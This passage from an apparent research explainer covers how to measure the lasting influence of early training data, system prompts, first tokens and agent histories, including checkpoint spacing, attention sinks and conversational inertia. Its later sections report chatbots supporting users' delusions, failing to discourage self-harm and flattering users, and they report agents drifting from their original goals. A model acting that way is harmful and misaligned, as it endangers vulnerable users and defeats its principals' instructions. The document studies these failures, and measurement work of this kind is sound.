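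The correlation also can't show whether the earliest text still has any effect, because it depends only on how the sequences rank against each other. Suppose sequences from the four quarters of training have advantages over unseen text of 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 nats. Adding 0.01 to all four would leave the ranking and the correlation unchanged, but even the earliest text would then have a lasting effect. Measuring that effect requires a comparison with unseen text.

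Potts shows a chart in which a Pythia-sized model at step 80,000 had the lowest loss on text from around step 75,000, followed by text from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. Its loss was highest on text it would not read until step 100,000. The text from step 5,000 thus appeared to keep a slight advantage over unseen text 75,000 steps after the model had read it. A control model that had read the data in a different order showed no such separation. But the curves drew closer together as training continued, so the advantage may still have been fading.

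### Effects that fall between checkpoints

Saved checkpoints can miss an effect that appears and fades within a few hundred steps. Potts describes an experiment by Jing Huang in which OLMo 2 7B trained once on an inserted text. The model's loss on that text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175. The loss stayed near 2.74 in a model trained without the text. A researcher who saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would almost certainly have missed both the low point and the first part of the rise.

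The profiles of Lesci and colleagues have this limitation because their first measurement for each stretch of data combines text the model had just trained on with text from up to 1,000 steps earlier. The table uses illustrative half-lives to show the average share of an effect that the next checkpoint would capture if exposures fell at random between checkpoints and the effect faded exponentially to zero.

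| Steps between checkpoints | Half-life of 100 steps | Half-life of 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 54% |
| 40,000 | 0.4% | 18% |

Pythia's checkpoint spacing of 1,000 steps is short enough to measure the slower effect but would miss most of the faster one. With SmolLM3's spacing of 40,000 steps, even the slower effect would look small. If an effect has a fast part and a slow part, widely spaced checkpoints may capture only the slow part. The persistence curve would then look flat from the first measurement, and the researcher would underestimate how much the model forgot.

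Averaging over more text makes the measurements more precise but can't show what happened between checkpoints. To see that, researchers can restart training from a saved state, rerun the relevant period on the same data and save the model every few steps.

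## Removing or replacing the opening of a conversation or task

A twin run for a conversation is a second run of the same model with a different opening, and it needs no training. Choosing what to change is difficult because the opening also shapes everything the model writes after it, and because the first token affects how the model works in a way that has little to do with the token's meaning.

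### Direct and carried effects

Suppose a system prompt tells an assistant to talk like a pirate, and 20 turns later 80 percent of its replies contain pirate words. The prompt is still in the context window and may still have an effect. But the window also contains 19 pirate replies, and the assistant may just be continuing in the same style.

Write Y(opening, later text) for the behaviour at the end of the conversation. Then

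total effect = Y(new opening, text that followed it) − Y(old opening, text that followed it)

direct effect = Y(new opening, same later text) − Y(old opening, same later text)

The carried effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. It passes through what the model, the user or the environment wrote or did between the opening and the measured reply. Suppose the model uses pirate words 80 percent of the time with the original prompt, 60 percent of the time with a plain prompt placed before the same 19 pirate replies, and never with a plain prompt and a fresh conversation. The total effect of changing the prompt is then −80 percentage points, of which −20 are direct and −60 are carried.

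The size of the direct effect depends on which later text the researcher holds fixed. If the pirate prompt is placed in front of 19 plain replies, the assistant might use pirate words 70 percent of the time, because the instruction is easy to follow. The direct effect would then be 70 points out of 80. Both this figure and the earlier one are correct, but this one is the effect of adding the prompt to a plain conversation, while the earlier one is the effect of removing it from a pirate conversation. Holding the later text fixed is equivalent to Rege's replay, so it can measure the direct effect but not the total.

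Researchers can delete an opening, replace it, or block attention to it. Deleting it is simplest, but this shortens the text and moves everything after the opening closer to the start. Replacing it with different text of the same length and format avoids both problems. Blocking attention leaves the opening in place but prevents later tokens from attending to it. If the block applies only to the final reply, information from the opening can still reach the reply through the internal states of the tokens in between, which did attend to the opening. If the block applies to every later token, the opening can influence the reply only through the wording of the text in between.

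### Why deletion can disrupt a model

A model's attention weights have to add up to 1. The weight on token i is

w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where s_i is a score for how relevant the token is. When nothing in the text is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and models tend to put it on the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, analyse why this habit, called an attention sink, is useful. The first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it, while its own internal state never changes in response to the rest of the text, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes this attention as independent of the token's content.

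Suppose the first token has a score of 5 and ten other tokens have a score of 0. The first token gets 94 percent of the weight and each of the others gets 0.6 percent. Without the first token, the others get 10 percent each, about 16 times as much. The model then mixes in a lot of irrelevant information, whatever the deleted token was.

Removing the opening of a context can severely damage a model's predictions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Xiao and colleagues in which dropping the oldest tokens to save memory worked until the first few tokens were gone, when perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude. Keeping just four initial tokens fixed the problem, although they carried almost no meaning. A jump in perplexity after the opening is removed therefore may not mean that the model depended heavily on what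 the opening said.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) reports the same problem when removing one component from models' internal states. Removing it from every token raised the perplexity of Google's Gemma-2-27B to 15 times its normal value, but removing it from every token except the first raised perplexity by only 10 percent.

Rerunning the shortened text from scratch may do less damage, because the first remaining token can become the attention sink. A matched replacement is still the better control. It should keep any marker that starts the text and change only the words whose influence the researcher wants to measure.

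### One word and the length of an answer

Changing the first word of a model's reasoning can directly have a large effect on the reasoning's length. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models reasoned at much greater length when they began with "Okay" or "Alright" than with "To" or "First", even when the researchers chose the word.

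The researchers then took existing reasoning, replaced its first token, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. The table shows how many more tokens the models wrote on school mathematics problems.

| Model | Original "Okay" or "Alright" | Changed to "To" | Changed to "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B parameters | 1,461 | 419 | 525 |
| Qwen, 7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 |
| Llama, 8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 |

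This token isn't the attention sink, because the question comes before it. The models hadn't broken down either, since accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points.

The opposite swap made reasoning longer, from 48 to about 500 further tokens in the smallest model, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning gets cut short just because the new word doesn't fit the old text. That figure comes from only 165 of the 500 questions, because most of the short reasoning ended before 200 tokens. The experiment could also swap "Okay" for "Alright" to measure the effect of changing the word without changing the kind of opening.

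The published figures also show how much the split between direct and carried effects can depend on the text held fixed. After its first 50 tokens of reasoning, the smallest model wrote another 1,609 tokens if it had started with "Okay" or "Alright" and another 118 if it had started with "To" or "First", a total effect of 1,491 tokens on the remaining length. With the next 49 tokens kept the same, changing the first word of the long reasoning removed about 1,300 of these tokens (87 percent), while changing the first word of the short reasoning added only about 622 (42 percent). The table gives the same calculation for all three models and for harder, competition-style problems.

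| Model | School problems, long text kept | School problems, short text kept | Harder problems, long text kept | Harder problems, short text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 87% | 42% | 60% | 78% |
| Qwen, 7B | 76% | 6% | 41% | 55% |
| Llama, 8B | 67% | 13% | 35% | 65% |

The figures in the third column may be low because a short solution to an easy problem is nearly finished after 50 tokens, so a different first word can no longer change much. Researchers who reported only one of these columns could describe the same effect as mostly direct or mostly carried, depending on the column.

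Liu and colleagues looked for where the first word has its effect by comparing the model's next-token probabilities under two different first words at every position in the same text. The 10 percent of positions with the largest differences accounted for 69 to 82 percent of the total difference. Blocking attention to the first word only at sensitive positions reduced the gap in length by 51 to 96 percent. Blocking it at every third position reduced the gap less, even though this covered more positions.

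The researchers also kept the first word but, at the sensitive positions, sampled the next token from the probabilities that the other first word would have produced. Reasoning that began with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and reasoning that began with "Okay" shrank by 53 to 90 percent. The first word apparently needs to influence only a few choices directly to change the length this much, because each choice stays in the text and affects what follows.

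The effect was weaker for programming. When 199 tokens were kept, changing to a short-reasoning word shortened the rest by only 5 to 13 percent. All three models had learned their reasoning from the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so other models may behave differently.

### Effects of earlier answers and requests

To measure how a model's earlier answer affects its next one, Armstrong asked each of 22 models a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then another question about the same thing. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as either "Yes" or "No", so the two versions differed in only one token. In 21 of the models, switching that answer changed the probability of a "Yes" to the next question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average.

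An earlier "Yes" often made a model less likely to answer "Yes" later. In one model, a "Yes" raised the chance of another "Yes" in only 12 percent of question pairs when the system prompt described a survey respondent, but in 81 percent when it described a helpful assistant. The system prompt can therefore determine whether an early answer makes the same answer more or less likely later, so an experiment with only one system prompt could get the general direction wrong.

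In longer conversations, models may need to look up a detail from several turns back. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied how eight models do this when users arrange things like restaurants and hotels. Just before a model acted, a simple classifier could tell from its internal state which kinds of detail mattered, such as area or price, but could identify the exact value only 18 to 31 percent of the time. When applied to the model's internal state at the point where the user had stated the value three turns earlier, the classifier was right 96 to 99 percent of the time. This suggests that the models retrieved most details from earlier turns when needed instead of carrying them forward.

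Blocking attention to the original mention confirmed that the models used it. With the mention blocked, they gave the correct value in 20.2 to 23.9 percent of cases, compared with 47.3 to 60.5 percent normally. Blocking other stretches of the same length changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points, so blocking alone didn't cause the drop. Replacing the internal states at the mention with those from a conversation that contained a different value made the models favour the new value.

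A detail can keep influencing a model after the user has corrected it. Suppose someone asks for a restaurant in the north and later asks for one in the centre instead. Dokme and Heck built pairs of conversations in which the early request was identical and only a later cue determined whether it still applied. Blocking the early mention lowered the log-odds of the value it named by 14.7 when the request still applied. When the request no longer applied, blocking it still lowered the log-odds by 6.3, which divides the odds by about 550.

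Right after a correction, all eight models depended more on the mention of the new value than on the mention of the old one. Four turns later, four of them showed no detectable difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. They may still have been using the new value. If later turns repeat it, a model can read it there, so blocking its original mention has less effect.

### Distance or position

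The opening of a text comes first and is also furthest from the word being predicted. For any given predicted word, a sentence's position in the text determines its distance from that word, so an apparent special effect of the opening may just be an effect of distance. Separating the two requires comparing sentences that are equally far from the word being predicted but at different places in their texts.

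Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, removed one earlier sentence at a time and measured how much worse a language model predicted a later passage. Removal hurt prediction for about 90 percent of sentences within 32 tokens of the passage, and for 55 to 60 percent of those more than 500 tokens away. If distant sentences made no difference, noise alone would make removal appear harmful about half the time, so their influence was small but probably real. Influence did not drop suddenly at any distance.

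At equal distances, a sentence's position made no difference to its influence in TED talks. In fiction, the first one or two sentences had slightly more influence, by at most about a tenth of the average sentence's influence. Barenholtz suggests this is because they introduce characters and things that come up again later.

A related measurement gives the shape of the decline. Barenholtz compared the benefit of earlier text in its proper order with the benefit of the same words scrambled. Across ten collections of text, the extra benefit per token fell roughly as

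P(d) ∝ 1/d

where d is the distance in tokens. Doubling the distance halves the influence, whether from 10 tokens to 20 or from 500 to 1,000. A persistence curve of this shape has no fixed half-life and no floor above zero.

These are direct effects, because the rest of the text stayed the same. They were measured in text that people wrote, at distances of up to 1,024 tokens. An author who introduces a character in the first sentence keeps writing about that character, so later sentences repeat much of the same information and removing the first sentence has little effect. If a model had to write the whole story without that sentence, the difference could be much larger.

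### Agents that imitate their own first steps

An early influence can affect an agent for many steps because the agent acts repeatedly and reads a record of its past actions. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in a maze in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*. The agent always had the same starting position and task, but the researchers gave it one of two histories of its last four steps. One was left, left, up, up, an efficient route to the starting position. The other was right, left, right, left, which only moved the agent back and forth. The agent then took up to 60 steps of its own.

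The bad history led to much worse results, even when the agent could see only its latest six rounds. The original four steps left that window after six new ones, so from then on their direct effect was zero. The likely explanation is that the agent copied the pattern:

1. It sees right, left, right, left, and continues with right, left.
2. After six steps, the window contains only the agent's own steps, but these also go right and left.
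3. Each new step replaces an old one with another example of the same pattern.

How long such an influence lasts depends more on how easily the agent breaks the pattern than on the size of the window. If the agent has a 2 percent chance of breaking the pattern at each step, it will still be repeating it after 60 steps about 30 percent of the time. With a 10 percent chance, that falls to 0.2 percent.

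The agent did better after a bad start when the software periodically cleared its history. Each time the history reached 12 rounds, the software deleted all but the latest one. A single step to the right doesn't look like a loop, so the agent had less to imitate. After the bad start, it scored 32.8 with periodic clearing and 3.1 with the six-round window, which would match 21 and 2 successes in 64 attempts. The early steps still seemed to have some influence despite the clearing, because the agent spent 12 percent of its time at the best position shown after a good start, but 8.3 percent after a bad one.

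A bad early step can also affect later behavior by putting the agent somewhere else in the maze. To separate this from imitation, researchers could stop the agent partway, leave it where it is and replace its recent history with neutral steps.

Clearing also helped on tasks other than mazes. The table shows average scores on eight tasks, including games and online shopping, for three models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

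| Model | Full history | Latest six rounds | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

The agent sees about six rounds on average in both of the last two columns, so the amount of history can't explain the difference between them. For Qwen3-8B, clearing beat a window of the same average length by 4.0 to 5.1 points at all four lengths tested. For Llama, the difference of 0.6 points is too small to interpret.

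Wan and colleagues call a model's tendency to copy its earlier replies conversational inertia. When models wrote a reply, each token gave extra attention to tokens at about the same place in their previous replies. Clearing the history reduced this attention by 7 percent. The researchers don't claim to have proved that this attention causes the poor performance, but copying would explain why removing useful information can help.

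Clearing can also hurt performance, because an agent may need something from the beginning. On difficult web research questions, agents scored 29.3 when each clearing kept the latest six rounds and 25.0 when it kept none. Replacing the cleared history with a summary doesn't always solve this. When agents had only a summary and their current observation, they answered before reaching the step limit in 64 percent of cases instead of 29 percent, but only 37 percent of those early answers were correct, instead of 56 percent. Wan and colleagues suspect that errors in the summaries misled the agents. If so, a summary can carry an early mistake forward after the original text is gone.

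Imitation also seems to matter when agents drift from an early goal. *Technical Report* (2025) examines agents that worked towards a temporary goal and were then supposed to return to their original one. Drift was lower when the temporary phase was replaced with an equally long message that repeated a single token, which gave the agent no behaviour to copy. Keeping the user's messages but replacing the agent's replies with repeated random sentences led to more drift. Distance from the original instructions was therefore not the main cause.

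Newer models may be less likely to start drifting but still continue a drift that is already under way. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most newer models stuck to their goal when they acted alone. When the researchers gave them a ready-made history of earlier actions, most drifted after the change of goal, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning and GPT-5.1 remained fully robust. The risk in actual use depends on both how often a model makes early mistakes and how it reacts to them, and a ready-made history tests only the reaction.

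### Early entries in an agent's memory

Some agents save records of completed tasks and retrieve them for similar tasks later, so an early action can influence a new conversation that contains none of the original text. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the more a new task resembled the retrieved ones, the more the agent's output resembled the old outputs.

Saved records of earlier tasks help an agent if the records are correct. An agent that saves everything also saves its mistakes, repeats them in later tasks, and then saves the repeated mistakes. Agents that stored only carefully selected records did well on tasks similar to earlier ones, while agents with error-filled memories did much worse, even when the retrieved tasks were very similar. The researchers also replaced the whole memory, comparing memories made of the agent's own outputs with memories of correct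 answers.

Measuring the influence of one early record would take a finer experiment. Suppose an agent files its first expense report in the wrong currency and saves it as a record. By the hundredth report, it may have saved 30 others with the same mistake. Deleting the first record at that point would measure only its direct effect, which could be close to zero because the other 30 remain. To measure the total effect, researchers would have to replace the first record with a correct one and have the agent redo all the later reports.

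### Drift in long conversations

Developers often assign an assistant a character in the opening instructions, and this character tends to fade. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, and whose explanation was that the system prompt receives less attention as the conversation grows. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking the model the same questions at intervals and comparing its answers with those from the start:

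drift at turn t = distance between the answer at turn t and the answer at turn 0

A rising score means the answers have changed, but the opening may still influence them just as much. For example, a character who has just heard bad news should answer a question about worries differently than before. To measure the opening's influence, researchers need the same conversation without the assigned character for comparison.

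*Persistent Personas?* (2025) compares models assigned a character with models assigned none. Over long dialogues, the personality scores of models with a character moved away from that character and towards the scores of models without one, especially in conversations about practical tasks. This is better evidence that the influence of the opening shrank. The dialogues were well within the models' context windows, so the models still had the instructions in context.

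The models may be drifting towards their trained default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most. But models can also drift away from their default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how closely a model's internal state matches its usual assistant character. Conversations about therapy and philosophy moved the state away from that character most often, while coding conversations generally left it stable and some writing conversations moved it back. The effect of subject suggests that distance from the opening isn't the only cause of drift.

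### Adding earlier messages to real conversations

The most serious concern about long conversations is that a chatbot gradually comes to support a user's delusions. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 18 people who had experienced psychological harm while using chatbots. They replayed stretches of up to 20 messages to newer models and judged each new reply. They always continued with the original conversation instead of the new reply, so a model's replies never affected its later prompts.

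GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, was also tested with earlier messages from the same conversation added before each stretch. With 350 more messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 percent of relevant replies, up from 30.0 percent. Because the recent messages were the same, the increase is a direct effect of the earlier ones.

A longer history contains more text, but it may also contain more examples of a chatbot behaving badly. To separate the two, Moore and colleagues fitted

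y = α + β_d × (added messages / 100) + β_p × (share of earlier replies with the behaviour / 0.1)

where y is 1 if the new reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β_d estimates the effect of 100 more messages among histories with the same share of bad replies. It was about 4 percentage points for delusional behaviour and 6 for inappropriate closeness to the user. Discouragement of harm fell by about 4 points. For flattery and for helping with harm, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

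This adjustment depends on how accurately the bad replies were labeled. An automatic judge labeled them, and it agreed with people only moderately well. If the judge missed some bad replies, part of their influence would appear to come from length. The formula also leaves out what the user says, which differs between the added messages and the rest. A matched replacement, such as 350 messages from an ordinary conversation about cooking, would help here too.

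Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages, so a simple comparison might reflect differences between long and short conversations. To address this, Moore and colleagues also published results for a fixed set of stretches at every context length. These results still concern the amount of earlier context, not the opening in particular. Testing the opening would require replacing the first 20 messages of a long conversation and keeping the rest.

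### How many independent conversations a claim needs

Suppose that a researcher compares the rate of some behaviour under two openings, p₁ and p₂, with a separate set of conversations for each. For 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level, each opening needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Rates under the two openings | Independent conversations per opening |
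|---|---|
| 3% and 33% | about 22 |
| 30% and 50% | about 90 |
| 30% and 40% | about 350 |
| 30% and 35% | about 1,370 |

The maze experiment's 64 attempts were therefore plenty to detect a difference as large as the one between clearing and the window. However, they all used the same maze and the same pair of histories, so they can't show how well the result generalizes to other mazes or histories.

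Using the same user messages with both openings can reduce the number of conversations needed. If the behaviour changes in 20 percent of conversations and the rates are 30 and 40 percent, about 150 pairs are enough. Showing that a 10-point effect has shrunk to 5 points takes roughly eight times as many conversations as detecting the original effect, because the difference is half as large and both estimates are uncertain. For the third row of the table, that is about 2,800 conversations per opening. The number is lower if the measurements at the two times are strongly correlated.

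Several replies from one conversation, or several conversations with one person, don't count as independent. If each person contributes m replies and any two of them have a correlation of r, then N replies are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. *DelusionEval* had about 350 replies for discouraging self-harm, but they came from only six people. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 52 independent replies for estimating a single rate. Moore and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole participants and then conversations, which gives honest error bars but can't make six people representative of all users.

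Repeated runs of one conversation don't count as independent conversations, and results from only a few runs can be very noisy because the model chooses words randomly. *Inherited Goal Drift* uses five runs per condition, so a model that drifts in none of them could still have a true drift rate as high as 45 percent.
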